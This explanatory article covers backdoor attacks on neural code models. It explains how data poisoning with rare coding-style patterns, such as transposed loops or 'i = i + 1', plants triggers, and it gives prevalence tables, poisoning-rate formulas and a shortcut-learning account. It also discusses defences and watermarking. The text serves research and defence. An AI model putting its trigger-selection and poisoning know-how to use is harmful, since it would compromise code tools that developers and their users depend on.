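# Why rare coding-style patterns make effective backdoor triggers in neural code models

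## What is a backdoor in a code model, and how do researchers measure one?

A neural code model is a neural network trained on source code to do programming tasks, such as finding bugs or translating a program into another language. A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give an output an attacker chose when the input contains a certain pattern, and behave normally otherwise. Researchers call the pattern the trigger and the chosen output the target output. A trigger can be as conspicuous as a pointless statement pasted into a function, or as subtle as an uncommon way of writing a loop. The subtle kind is harder to recognize because programmers also write uncommon loops for innocent reasons.

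Six tasks are common in this research. Defect detection labels a function as defective or not defective, and clone detection labels two functions as doing the same thing or not. Translation converts code from one language to another, such as Java to C#. Repair turns a buggy function into a corrected one. Summarisation describes what a function does or, in a shorter form of the task, predicts its name from its body. Completion suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. The first two tasks are classification, where the model picks one of two labels. In the other four, the model generates text, and this difference strongly affects how researchers measure a backdoor.

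Most experiments use public benchmarks and fairly small models. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested style triggers on CodeBERT (125 million parameters), CodeT5 (220 million) and StarCoder (3 billion). The datasets contained 27,318 C functions for defect detection, 1.7 million pairs of Java functions for clone detection, 11,800 Java–C# pairs for translation and 58,350 pairs of buggy and fixed functions for repair. There was also a summarisation dataset in four languages.

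### From altered data to a working backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering part of a model's training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. Suppose a team trains a defect detector on 10,000 labelled C functions collected from public sources, and an attacker has slipped 100 altered functions into the collection. Each of the 100 was originally defective. The attacker rewrote its loops in an unusual but equivalent form, which left the bug in place, and changed its label to "not defective".

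During training, the network's weights are adjusted to reduce the error between its predicted label for each function and the recorded one. The 9,900 unaltered functions teach it to use whatever real signs of defects it can find. In the 100 altered functions, those signs point to "defective" but the recorded label is "not defective", so the network can reduce its error by treating the unusual loop as evidence of "not defective". The team then tests the detector on clean functions, finds the accuracy it expected and deploys the detector. It still flags a defective function with ordinary loops but misses the same function when its loops are written in the unusual form.

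In this example the loop form is the trigger, "not defective" is the target output, and the poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 1%. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, put the idea in a compact form that later work has kept. A backdoor is a pair of operations: *t* rewrites an input *x* so that it contains the trigger, and *r* turns the correct output *y* into the one the attacker wants. The poisoned training set consists of ordinary pairs (*x*, *y*) together with some pairs (*t*(*x*), *r*(*y*)). If *F* is the model after training, then

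$$\text{attack success rate} = \Pr\big[F(t(x)) = r(y)\big],$$

which in practice means the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the target output. The operation *r* can be static, with the same output for every triggered input, or dynamic, with an output that depends on the correct one (for instance the right method name with an extra word in front).

A high attack success rate alone proves little. A model that answers "not defective" to everything scores 100%. So researchers need a second number, the false trigger rate, which Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, define as the probability that the model gives the attacker's output on a clean input with no trigger in it:

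$$\text{false trigger rate} = \Pr\big[F(x) = r(y)\big].$$

An attacker wants the first number high and the second near zero. Keeping the second low is especially hard with style triggers, because some clean inputs will contain the pattern as part of their author's normal style.

A backdoored model's accuracy on clean inputs also has to stay normal. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models*, describe developers who collect data, train a model, test it and deploy it only if it performs well. A poisoned model that does visibly worse than expected therefore never reaches users. But a good test score is no evidence of safety, because an ordinary test set contains few or no triggered inputs. When Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) poisoned under 1% of the training data in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*,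 the mean accuracy of their defect detectors stayed within 0.6 points of the clean model's 63.1%.

### Success without a backdoor

The 63.1% figure is easier to interpret given the mix of labels in the data. In the defect data that Ye and colleagues describe, 54.2% of the functions are defective, so a detector that labeled every function defective would be right about 54% of the time. Defect detectors of this kind make many mistakes, and some of those mistakes happen to be the outputs an attacker wants.

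Lee and colleagues measured the effect directly by training CodeBERT without any poisoning and then giving it defective functions containing triggers it had never seen. It labelled between 51% and 63% of them "not defective", depending on the trigger. They tested only functions whose correct label was "defective". If they had included the others, correct answers would also have counted as successful attacks. On clone detection, where the clean model is much better, the same measurement gave about 8%. On repair, they assumed the figure was practically zero, because success there requires the model to write one particular patch exactly, which a clean model is very unlikely to do by accident.

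The same attack success rate can mean different things depending on this baseline. In one comparison, Lee and colleagues poisoned randomly chosen examples at a rate of 0.1%, using as the trigger a conditional statement whose condition is always false. The attack success rate was 60.6% for defect detection and 60.2% for clone detection, but the first is only 3.9 points above the clean model's rate, while the second is 52 points above it. The clone detection figure is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 38 points, so the backdoor evidently worked far better in some runs than in others. With a different trigger, which replaces a number with an equivalent expression, the same procedure gave 53.8% on defect detection, below the clean model's 58.1%, so it probably planted no backdoor.

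Not every study reports the baseline this way. Ye and colleagues list an attack success rate of 0.00% for clean CodeT5 and StarCoder models, including defect detectors with accuracies of about 61%. The zeros probably mean that no attack took place, since a detector that is wrong on two functions in five is unlikely to catch every defective one. Their success rates on defect detection therefore probably include a fair amount of ordinary error, which matters much more when the reported rate is 30% than when it is 95%.

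### Two kinds of attacker

A defender also needs to know how much of the process the attacker controls. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), a study of code completion, draws the basic distinction between two kinds of attacker. One can only add files to public repositories that someone else will use to build a training set. The other trains or modifies the model and passes it on.

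An attacker who can only add data has little control over training, because somebody else picks the architecture, the training settings and the rest of the data. In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume two further limits: only some of the attacker's examples reach the victim's training set, and the clean code around them may look quite unlike the code on which the attacker designed the trigger. Ye and colleagues also assume an attacker with no access to the victim's private data or model. A pattern's rarity matters most in this kind of attack, because the attacker cannot remove the clean examples that already contain the pattern.

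An attacker who publishes a whole model can monitor the backdoor during training and retrain the model until the backdoor works. The backdoor can also survive further training by the user. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, planted backdoors in general-purpose code models before anyone had adapted them to a task, and found attack success rates above 97% on the code-understanding tasks the models were later used for.

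The first attacker is more realistic for some models than for others. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) points out that outsiders usually have no access to the training data and pipelines of large hosted models, which makes training-time attacks on them hard in practice. An attacker who posts code in public does not need such access, but cannot know whether a company will collect the code or filter it out. The experiments with known poisoning rates do not test this step, because they assume the poisoned examples entered the training data.

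### What a code trigger must leave intact

Researchers took the idea of a backdoor from work on images and ordinary text, where triggers are easy to add. A small patch in the corner of a photograph does not spoil it, and swapping in a synonym leaves a sentence readable. In code, however, a single misplaced token can stop a program from compiling or change what it does. According to Lee and colleagues, a triggered program must meet three conditions to survive the checks that data collectors apply: it must still compile, it must behave as before, and its trigger must be rare in natural code so that ordinary inputs do not set off the backdoor.

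The requirement to preserve the program's behaviour is not absolute. Schuster and colleagues kept their poisoned files syntactically correct but allowed them to be broken as programs, reasoning that nobody runs a training file. The requirement matters more when the model is in use. If adding the trigger changed what the program does, the correct answer might change too, and a different output from the model would no longer show that a backdoor was at work. If the behaviour stays the same, buggy code still has its bug, so the correct label is still "defective".

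### Inserted triggers

Two backdoor designs appeared within weeks of each other in the summer of 2020. In one, Schuster and colleagues trained completion models to suggest an old, insecure encryption mode on the line where a programmer chooses one. Programmers write such lines anyway, so the attacker didn't need to insert a trigger into the user's code. In a model based on GPT-2, an early language model, the attack raised the probability that the insecure mode was the top suggestion from 0% to 100%. A narrower version raised it to 73% in one chosen repository and left it near zero elsewhere.

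In a slightly earlier paper, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi used triggers that the attacker adds to a program as dead code, meaning statements that never run and so cannot affect the result. A fixed trigger was the same statement every time. A grammatical trigger was generated for each program by drawing at random from a small set of rules that varied the condition and the message inside. On the task of guessing a method's name, with a single static target, 1% poisoning gave success rates between 93.6% and 99.9% across two model designs and two languages, with normal scores on clean code. With dynamic targets, success rates stayed below 70% even at 10% poisoning. The researchers were surprised that grammatical triggers worked almost as well as fixed ones. This result is relevant to style triggers because it shows that a model can learn to recognize a kind of statement even when the exact wording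 keeps changing.

People easily notice dead code. In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead added a short tag to the name of a function or variable, much as a programmer might turn `function()` into `function_aux()`. Their models searched for code that matches a plain-English question, so they measured success by how high flawed code ranked in the results. Changing one name lifted it into the top 11%, though the tags must be chosen with some care to suit the search term. Human reviewers looking for poisoned examples reached an F1 score of 0.98 against dead code and 0.43 against the tags, where 1 means they caught every poisoned example and raised no false alarms.

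Yang and colleagues developed AFRAIDOOR, which renames variables differently in every program. It first trains a simple model on clean data, then looks for the new names that push that model hardest towards the target output. Poisoned examples need not share names, so they do not cluster together the way examples with identical dead code do. A standard defence that looks for outliers in a model's internal representations caught 1.4% of these triggers on summarisation and 29.8% on method naming, against 94.7% and 89.5% for fixed dead code. Three human reviewers found 4.5% of them and all of the fixed ones, though three people is a very small panel. However, Chang and colleagues found that names tuned on one dataset are much less effective when the victim model trains on another. Their own attack, which searches for names that depend less on the dataset, did 12.4% better across datasets than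 the best earlier one.

*Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and colleagues, 2024) gives six aspects by which to compare these trigger designs: the stage of training at which the trigger enters, how many parts of the input it spans (code alone, or code and comments), whether the attacker chooses particular examples to alter, whether the trigger's content varies, whether it changes what the code means, and how many tokens (the units in which a model reads text) it takes up. In all four attacks in the table, the trigger enters when developers adapt an existing model or train one for a task, rather than during general pre-training.

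| Attack | Trigger | Examples altered | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | A context already in the code | Any, or only files like those of one developer or repository | Fixed | Several tokens |
| Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi | Dead code | Chosen at random | Fixed, or drawn from a grammar | Several tokens |
| Sun and colleagues | Tag in a name | Those whose description contains a chosen word | Fixed for each chosen word | One token |
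| Yang and colleagues | Renamed variables | Chosen at random | Different for each input | Several tokens |

The taxonomy conflicts with the papers it classifies on two points. Hussain and colleagues class dead code as changing a program's meaning, but Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi chose it because it doesn't. Hussain and colleagues also place the trigger used by Sun and colleagues in the English query. The query contains the word the attacker targets, but the trigger is in the code.

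Style triggers fit the scheme awkwardly. Ye and colleagues classify both dead code and altered names as injection, whereas their own style triggers replace a common construction already in the program with a rarer one that does the same job. The pattern is the same in every poisoned example, but the tokens differ because each program has its own variables and loop bodies. In that respect, style triggers are closest to the grammatical triggers of 2020, but they don't add a telltale extra statement.

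Most of this history concerns models that are small and old by 2026 standards. Syros and colleagues have since tested current reasoning models inside coding agents, which are programs that edit files and run commands on a user's machine, and reached attack success rates of up to 96.2%. Their attacker trains and publishes the model, and their example of a trigger is a fixed keyword. Their results show that current models can carry backdoors, but not whether an attacker could plant one with only a few poisoned examples in a rare coding style, which would be harder.

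## Which features of coding style can serve as triggers, and how rare are they?

Programmers constantly choose between equivalent ways of writing code, such as where to break a line, what to call a counter, and whether to write a loop with `for` or `while`. Researchers who use these choices to identify a program's author have done much of the cataloguing. *RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts the choices into four layers. The layout layer covers indentation, empty lines, brackets and comments. The lexical layer covers individual words and symbols, especially names. The syntactic layer covers how statements are built, such as whether a variable is initialized on the line that declares it. The semantic layer, in the paper's usage, covers control flow and data flow, including the choice of loop.

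Layout makes a poor trigger because it rarely survives. A formatter, such as Black for Python or Prettier for JavaScript, parses a program and prints it again by fixed rules, so an odd indent or a stray blank line comes out looking like everyone else's. If a formatter runs before training, the model never sees the pattern. If it runs only on the code that users later submit, the backdoor is in the model but nothing sets it off. Ye and colleagues rule out whitespace and line breaks as triggers for this reason, and Li and colleagues also left layout out of their list of 23 style attributes. (The uniformity that formatters produce can itself help an attacker, if the trigger is a formatter's whole style and not one detail of layout.)

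The other layers of style usually survive formatting. A formatter will tidy the spaces in `i = i + 1`, but it won't turn the statement into `i++` or rename the variable. Linters, which check code against a list of rules, threaten the attacker more because some of their rules cover names and idioms. But a project has to enable those rules, and Ye and colleagues advise choosing patterns that the usual tools don't flag or change.

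Here are three pairs of equivalent C code, with the more common form first. The first pair differs in a single statement:

```c
i++;
```
```c
i = i + 1;
```

The second differs in where a variable gets its initial value:

```c
int count = 0;
```
```c
int count;
count = 0;
```

The third differs in the structure of a loop. Ye and colleagues call the second version "transposed", because the starting value, the test and the increment have all moved out of the loop's header:

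```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    total += a[i];
}
```
```c
i = 0;
for (;;) {
    if (i >= n) break;
    total += a[i];
    i++;
}
```

Most C textbooks, at least, would use the first form. The counts below show that intuition about which form is common is wrong for the second pair.

These equivalences hold only under certain conditions. `i++` and `i = i + 1` are interchangeable only where nothing else in the line uses the result. A `continue` statement in the loop body would jump to `i++` in the ordinary loop but skip it in the transposed loop, which could then run forever. A tool that rewrites code has to handle such cases or leave them unchanged.

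### Replacing code instead of adding it

An inserted trigger, such as a statement that never runs, can go into almost any function. A style trigger fits fewer functions because it replaces code that must already be there. A function without a loop can't carry a loop trigger, and one that never counts anything can't carry an unusual increment. The advantage of a style trigger is that it adds no superfluous code. A compiler-like check for unreachable code can find and delete a statement that never runs, but every statement in a rewritten loop is needed.

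The attacker can't make these replacements reliably with a text search, because a search for `i++` would find it inside comments and would miss `count ++`. Ye and colleagues therefore use tree-sitter, a parser that turns source code into a syntax tree. In the tree, the ordinary loop above is a single for-loop node with four parts: the starting value, the condition, the increment and the body. They find the pattern by looking for nodes with those parts, regardless of variable names or spacing, and rewrite the loop by reassembling the parts in the other form. They skip code inside macros, where a rewrite could produce a syntax error once the macro expands.

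The tool replaces every equivalent form in a poisoned example. If the trigger is `i = i + 1`, then every `i++` and `++i` in the function becomes `i = i + 1`. Ye and colleagues consider this necessary for a consistent signal. A triggered function therefore differs from ordinary code both because it contains the rare form and because it lacks the common one. A programmer who writes `i = i + 1` once may well write `i++` a few lines later.

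### How common is each pattern?

Ye and colleagues list 25 patterns for C, C++ and Java, grouped into nine types. Patterns of the same type can replace one another. Seven of the nine types have close counterparts in the *RoPGen* list, which is unsurprising because the two papers share two authors. In *RoPGen*, Li and colleagues left out forms that people rarely use, because an attacker who wants to pass for another programmer has no reason to write them. An attacker planting a backdoor wants those rare forms, and the transposed loop is among the ones Ye and colleagues added.

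To measure how common each pattern is, Ye and colleagues used The Stack, a public collection of source code in 358 programming languages, and split it by language. For each example in a collection *D*, they parse the code and check whether pattern *P* occurs in it at all. The prevalence of the pattern is then

$$\text{prevalence}(P) = \frac{\text{number of examples in } D \text{ that contain } P}{\text{number of examples in } D}.$$

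An example counts once, whether it contains the pattern one time or fifty. For C, the figures are as follows.

| Type | Patterns and their prevalence in C |
|---|---|
| Names | `my_name` 22.59%; `myName` 16.41%; `MyName` 6.07%; loop variables such as `o` or `p` 3.25%; `_myname` 1.48% |
| Where local variables are declared | At the start of their scope 52.10%; at first use 43.68% |
| Updating a variable | `num += 1` 54.20%; `num = num + 1` 3.41% |
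| Where local variables get a first value | Separately from the declaration 88.43%; in the same statement 49.98% |
| Several variables of one type | Declared in separate statements 67.37%; declared together 33.00% |
| Increments | `i++` 21.13%; `++i` 8.81%; `i=i+1` 1.73%; `i+=1` 0.44% |
| Loops | `for` 21.24%; `while` 14.88%; `do-while` under 10% |
| Form of a `for` loop | Standard 27.92%; transposed 1.71%; no condition in the header 0.30% |
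| Arrays | Memory allocated while the program runs 0.46%; the alternative is a fixed size |

Ye and colleagues treat a pattern as rare enough to be a trigger if its prevalence is below 10%. They justify this threshold by the success of their attacks. It doesn't follow from the three groups they sort the figures into (under 1%, 1% to 20%, and over 20%), since it falls in the middle of the second. The nearest figures on either side of the threshold are 8.81% for `++i` and 14.88% for `while` loops, so a slightly different threshold would pick out much the same patterns.

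Some of the individual figures look inconsistent. Standard `for` loops appear in 27.92% of examples and `for` loops of any kind in 21.24%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same examples. `num += 1` and `i+=1` differ only in the variable name, yet their prevalence is 54.20% and 0.44%. Presumably the first count includes every statement of the form `x += y` and the second only a narrow kind of counter, but the catalogue defines its patterns by example rather than by exact rule. The figures are probably good enough to tell a very common form from a very rare one, but they are too imprecise to show that a pattern at 1.5% is more common than one at 0.5%.

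A pattern's measured frequency also depends on which examples are included in the total. Transposed loops appear in 1.71% of all C examples, but many C examples have no `for` loop in which the pattern could appear. Among examples with a `for` loop, the share is roughly 6% to 8%, depending on which of the two inconsistent `for` figures is right.

An attacker can make a rarer trigger by requiring two patterns at once, which is called a composite trigger. The combination can never be more common than the rarer of the two patterns. If these habits were independent, the prevalence of leading underscores together with `i = i + 1` would be 1.48% of 1.73%, or about one example in 4,000. But someone with one old-fashioned habit is likely to have others, so the true prevalence could be much higher.

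The list is far from complete. Ye and colleagues name several kinds of pattern they didn't test, including rarely used language features (such as Python's `else` after a `for` loop), functional constructs in otherwise conventional code, and recursive solutions to problems that most programmers would solve with a simple loop.

### Rare in which code?

How rare a pattern is depends on the language. `i += 1` is among the rarest forms in the C table, but it is the normal way to count in Python, which has no `++` operator. An attacker therefore has to measure rarity separately for each language. Part of the catalogue also doesn't apply to some languages, since Python has no `do-while` loop and Go has no `while` keyword.

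Ye and colleagues chose separate triggers for each language, but their lists are a poor guide to how prevalence varies between languages. The list for Java translation includes augmented assignment, the `num += 1` style, which more than half of the C examples contain. By their rule, its prevalence in Java should be below 10%, which would be surprising, since Java programmers use `+=` freely. The lists also label the clone detection data as C++ and the repair data as Python, although they describe both datasets as Java elsewhere. The list labeled Python includes `do-while` loops, which Python doesn't have.

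Even within one language, how often a pattern occurs varies widely between projects. Leading underscores occur in 1.48% of the C examples in The Stack, yet Ye and colleagues picked that pattern for one of their defect-detection experiments because, they write, it was abundant in the defect-detection dataset. An attacker who can't see the victim's data has to estimate prevalence from public code, and this case shows how far off the estimate can be. Even a precise estimate from a large public collection may not be representative of one company's code.

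Length matters too, because the measure asks only whether a pattern occurs at least once. Suppose that 2% of all increments are written `i = i + 1`, at random. A function with one increment then has a 2% chance of containing the pattern, but a file with 20 increments has a chance of

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

Real programmers are more consistent than that, so the figure for files is lower. Still, prevalence measured on whole files tends to overstate how often the pattern appears in single functions, and most benchmarks in this field consist of single functions.

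Finally, the figures will become outdated, since The Stack dates from 2022. Help Net Security's *Can your coding style predict whether your code is vulnerable?* (2026) reports that code from language models tends to be uniform and free of personal habits, and that such code is now common in production repositories. If that continues, patterns that were already unusual will probably become rarer in new code. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on recent code.

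### Style triggers in prose

Researchers used style as a trigger in ordinary text several years before Ye and colleagues built their catalogue for code. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrote sentences in the style of Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, romantic poetry or song lyrics, and trained models for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that style has little to do with the right answer in most tasks, which applies equally to code. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all cases.

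Qi and colleagues trained the target model to tell ordinary sentences from versions of them rewritten in each style, then chose the style on which it did best. They didn't count how common each style was. Their test measures how easily the model can distinguish a style, which is related to rarity, but a rare style could still be hard to recognise. They also added a second training objective, classifying each example as poisoned or not, to make sure that the model learned something as abstract as style. An attacker who can only contribute data can't add a training objective.

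A year later, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, stressed that style also leaves no fixed word for a defence to find, because each sentence gets its own paraphrase. A transposed loop has no such fixed word either.

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) notes that a distinctive style, such as that of the Bible, may work better as a backdoor but is also easier to spot as an outlier, and that the effect depends on how far the style is from the dataset's natural distribution. The attacker therefore looks for a compromise between effectiveness and stealth. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) recommend styles without obvious formal features or rare usages, and add informal, legal and step-by-step writing to the older literary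 styles. They had a language model do the rewriting. One of their examples turns a plain question about databases into one about how to "portray the bond betwixt two or more entities", which a human reader would surely notice. Yet in tests on tasks that the attacker hadn't known about in advance, the Bible style had a success rate of at least 97.0% on every model, with at most 2.5% false positives. In their scenario, though, the attacker supplies the whole model.

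A parser can detect coding patterns such as transposed loops, so both attackers and defenders can calculate how rare these patterns are. Rarity is harder to measure for prose styles because no simple rule determines whether a sentence is biblical in style.

### Style as a watermark

The closest precursor in code is *CodeMark* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023), a method that lets owners of code datasets prove that someone trained a completion model on their data without permission. It hides an association between two harmless style patterns in the dataset. In one version, code that creates an empty list with `list()` instead of `[]` is followed by `range(0, n)` instead of `range(n)`, and a model trained on the data learns this association. To test a suspect model, the owner gives it pieces of code with `list()` and the same pieces with `[]`, then checks whether it produces `range(0, n)` significantly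 more often after `list()`. In the main experiments, the test detected the watermark in all the watermarked models and in none of the clean ones.

CodeMark also counts patterns with a syntax tree, but in finer detail. It treats each name or value in a statement as either fixed or open, so a statement with *n* such elements yields 2ⁿ − 1 patterns, excluding the one with nothing left open. Its aim is nearly the reverse of the prevalence threshold's, because it looks for *popular* patterns that have an equivalent form. The Python training data had 412,178 functions, with 89,614 places where `[]` could become `list()` and 13,074 where `range(n)` could become `range(0, n)`. The two occurred together often enough to give 4,083 watermarked instances, about one for every hundred functions. A pair with too few such places would leave too weak a watermark.

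So a good style trigger needs a rare form and a common form that it can replace. The C table shows only the rare forms. `i = i + 1` is attractive to an attacker partly because it is rare and partly because many functions contain an `i++` that it could replace.

The owner of a dataset can also edit every example in it. CodeMark rewrites every place where the two patterns could occur together, so no example is left in which `list()` is followed by the ordinary `range(n)`. Neither form therefore has to be rare, as long as the two have no natural connection. An outside attacker, who can't edit the clean examples, does need a rare form. Someone who copies a watermarked dataset can dilute the mark by mixing in other code, though most of the watermarks survived when only 20% of the dataset carried them.

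People found these changes hard to spot. Sun, Song and colleagues showed 22 developers short pieces of code in three rounds, telling them more about the watermarks each time. The developers flagged 15.6% to 17.8% of the style-watermarked pieces as suspicious, and 10.9% to 27.6% of the unaltered ones. For an earlier method that inserts dead code, the share flagged rose from 43.9% to 70.7% as the developers learned more.

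Software has done better. *DeCoMa* (2025) presents a tool that reduces code to standardised templates and then looks for pairs of elements that occur together unusually often. It found all the watermarked examples in each of 14 tests, even when a watermark appeared in only 0.1% of the data. That result doesn't measure how many innocent examples the tool also threw out, but models trained on the remaining data performed about as well as before. Searching for pairs suits CodeMark watermarks, which consist of two patterns in the code. A defender against style triggers may not have that advantage, because a backdoor in a defect detector can link a single pattern to a label.

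## Why should a rare pattern be easier for a model to learn as a trigger?

Suppose the trigger in the earlier example of 10,000 C functions, 100 of them poisoned, is a name that begins with an underscore. In The Stack, 1.48% of C examples contain such a name. At that rate, about 147 of the 9,900 clean functions contain the trigger by accident. A carrier is any training example, clean or poisoned, that contains the pattern. This dataset has about 247 carriers, and the model can learn what a leading underscore means only from their labels.

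All 100 poisoned carriers have the target label, "not defective". In the benchmark that Ye and colleagues used, 45.8% of functions have that label, so if underscores are unrelated to defects, about 67 of the 147 clean carriers have it too. In total, about 167 of the 247 carriers, or 68%, have the target label.

Now suppose the trigger is a much more common habit, separating words in names with underscores (`my_name`), which appears in 22.59% of C examples. The attacker's 100 poisoned functions are now mixed with 2,236 clean functions that also contain the pattern, 1,024 of which are labeled "not defective". The target label therefore appears on 1,124 of the 2,336 functions with the pattern, or 48%. The share among functions in general is 46%, so the pattern is almost useless for predicting the label.

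In general, with poisoning rate *a*, prevalence *p* and a share *q* of clean carriers that already have the target label,

$$\text{share of carriers with the target label} = \frac{a + (1-a)\,p\,q}{a + (1-a)\,p}.$$

If the pattern were a model's only evidence, the model would minimize either of the usual training losses, squared error or cross-entropy, by predicting this share as the probability of the target label. The table gives the share for four patterns from the C catalogue.

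| Pattern and prevalence | *q* = 45.8%, 1% poisoned | *q* = 45.8%, 5% poisoned | *q* = 0, 1% poisoned | *q* = 0, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `_myname`, 1.48% | 68% | 88% | 41% | 78% |
| `++i`, 8.81% | 51% | 66% | 10% | 37% |
| `my_name`, 22.59% | 48% | 56% | 4% | 19% |
| First value set separately, 88.43% | 46% | 49% | 1% | 6% |

The columns with *q* = 0 apply when the target output appears in no clean example, such as one particular sentence in a summary. Every clean carrier is then evidence against the backdoor. The share falls from 68% to 41% for rare patterns and from 48% to 4% for common ones, so the gap between them widens. A share of 41% can still be enough for the backdoor to work in such a task, because the other 59% is spread over many different outputs.

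These figures are illustrative. The prevalences come from The Stack, but the label mix comes from a different dataset, in which leading underscores are abundant. The assumption that a clean pattern is unrelated to defects is also a guess.

The 68% also somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage. An attack on a defect detector succeeds only on defective functions, and a good detector would compare the poisoned functions with other defective ones. Of the 147 clean carriers, about 79 are defective, so 100 out of 179 defective carriers, or 56%, have the wrong label. For `my_name`, the figure is under 8%. Real detectors are poor at recognising defects, so what they learn from the pattern probably falls between the 68% and 56% calculations.

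By the same formula, to reach a given share, an attacker must raise the ratio of poisoned to clean examples in proportion to the pattern's prevalence. To give `my_name` the 68% share that leading underscores reach with 1% poisoning, an attacker would have to poison about 13% of the dataset.

Researchers who study backdoors in ordinary text use the same share. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023), it is the starting point for a filter that looks for words tied too closely to one label. They turn it into a z-score, which measures how far the share lies from what chance would produce:

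$$z = \frac{\text{share among carriers} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where *p*₀ is the share of the target label in the whole training set and *n* is the number of carriers. In the example above, *p*₀ is 46.3% after poisoning. The z-score is about 6.8 for leading underscores and 1.7 for `my_name`. Plenty of harmless features in a dataset will be 1.7 standard deviations from the average by luck, so neither a model nor a defender has much reason to single out the second pattern. The first stands out to both.

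The z-score also rises with *n* when the share stays the same, so a word that appears in only three examples can't reach a high score, however lopsided its labels are. *BITE* (2022), a backdoor attack on text classifiers, therefore chooses its trigger words by the largest bias they could reach after poisoning, not by rarity. A rare pattern helps the attacker because it is the easiest way to have few clean examples that contain the trigger.

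### One weight, pulled in two directions

Counting shows what the data contain, but a network adjusts weights, so it's worth checking that training leads to the same place. Suppose a model already gets every clean example right without using the pattern. Now give the pattern a single weight *w*, which the model adds to its score for the target output whenever the pattern is present. On a clean carrier the right amount to add is 0. On a poisoned carrier it is 1. Leaving out everything that doesn't depend on *w*, the average squared error is

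$$L(w) = (1-a)\,p\,w^2 + a\,(1-w)^2.$$

The error is smallest where its slope is zero, which means

$$(1-a)\,p\,w = a\,(1-w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,p}.$$

The poisoned carriers push the weight up towards 1, and the clean carriers pull it back towards 0. The pull gets stronger as *w* grows, because a larger weight causes more error on clean code. Training stops where the two balance, at the value given by the counting formula with *q* = 0. This best weight is 0.41 for leading underscores and 0.04 for `my_name`.

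At the very start of training, when *w* is 0, the slope of the error is −2*a*. The prevalence doesn't appear in it. So in this model a rare trigger is no quicker to learn in the first few steps than a common one, since no clean carrier objects to a weight that is still zero. The difference is in where learning ends. The remaining error on a poisoned example, (1 − *w*)², settles at about 0.35 for the rare pattern and 0.92 for the common one. (Trigger sensitivity, a measure Ye and colleagues use to choose triggers, is based on how far this kind of loss falls in the early epochs.)

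The formula also shows that rarity has diminishing returns. At 1% poisoning, the weight rises from 0.41 to 0.91 as prevalence falls from 1.48% to 0.1%, but only from 0.91 to 0.99 as it falls further to 0.01%. Once the clean carriers are far fewer than the poisoned ones, there is little left to gain. Most training methods also penalise large weights, which adds a constant λ to the denominator:

$$w = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,p + \lambda}.$$

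If λ is much larger than *p*, making the pattern rarer changes almost nothing, and only more poisoned examples will help.

Taken literally, the one-weight model underestimates how well attacks work. If a score above one half flips the answer, the trigger works only when poisoned carriers outnumber clean ones, so at 1% poisoning the pattern's prevalence must be about 1% or less. Experiments on frequency have found backdoors that work at prevalences well above that limit. A real network can also use the code around the pattern, and it isn't limited to adding up independent pieces of evidence.

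### Shortcuts

Ye and colleagues explain the advantage of rare patterns by shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of deep learning to this problem, in which a network relies on a surface cue that gives the right answers on its training data instead of learning what the task was supposed to teach. In a language example from He and colleagues, models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another learn to answer "contradiction" when a word such as *nobody* or *never* appears, because such words happen to go with that label in the training data.

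A consistent coding style is a good candidate for a shortcut. To decide whether a function has a bug, a model may need to follow a pointer through several branches and compare an index with the length of an array. It can detect a transposed loop just by recognising a short arrangement of tokens, which is the same in every poisoned function, whereas the bugs differ.

Ye and colleagues write that a rare pattern has a "strong, exclusive correlation" with the poisoned label, which compels the model to learn the false association "instead of" the legitimate features. "Instead of" is too strong, because the model must learn the backdoor in addition to the task. With 1% poisoning, the other 99% of the examples still teach the model to use the legitimate features, and clean accuracy hardly changes. The argument is more convincing for the poisoned examples alone. Their legitimate features don't match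 their label, so a network can fit them only by memorising each one separately or by learning the pattern they share, which is easier.

Shortcut learning also depends on how easily a model can extract a feature, not only on how often the feature occurs with the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with a "core" feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature that was at most as reliable but easier to extract, mostly because they scaled it up. Networks favoured the shortcut when the two features were equally reliable, and even when it was less reliable, provided it was available enough. In one such setting, the shortcut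 was 85% reliable and 64 times larger. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the more available feature.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) gave image networks several cues that predicted the label equally well, and found that the networks leaned towards simple ones such as colour. Their explanation is that many more weight settings implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule.

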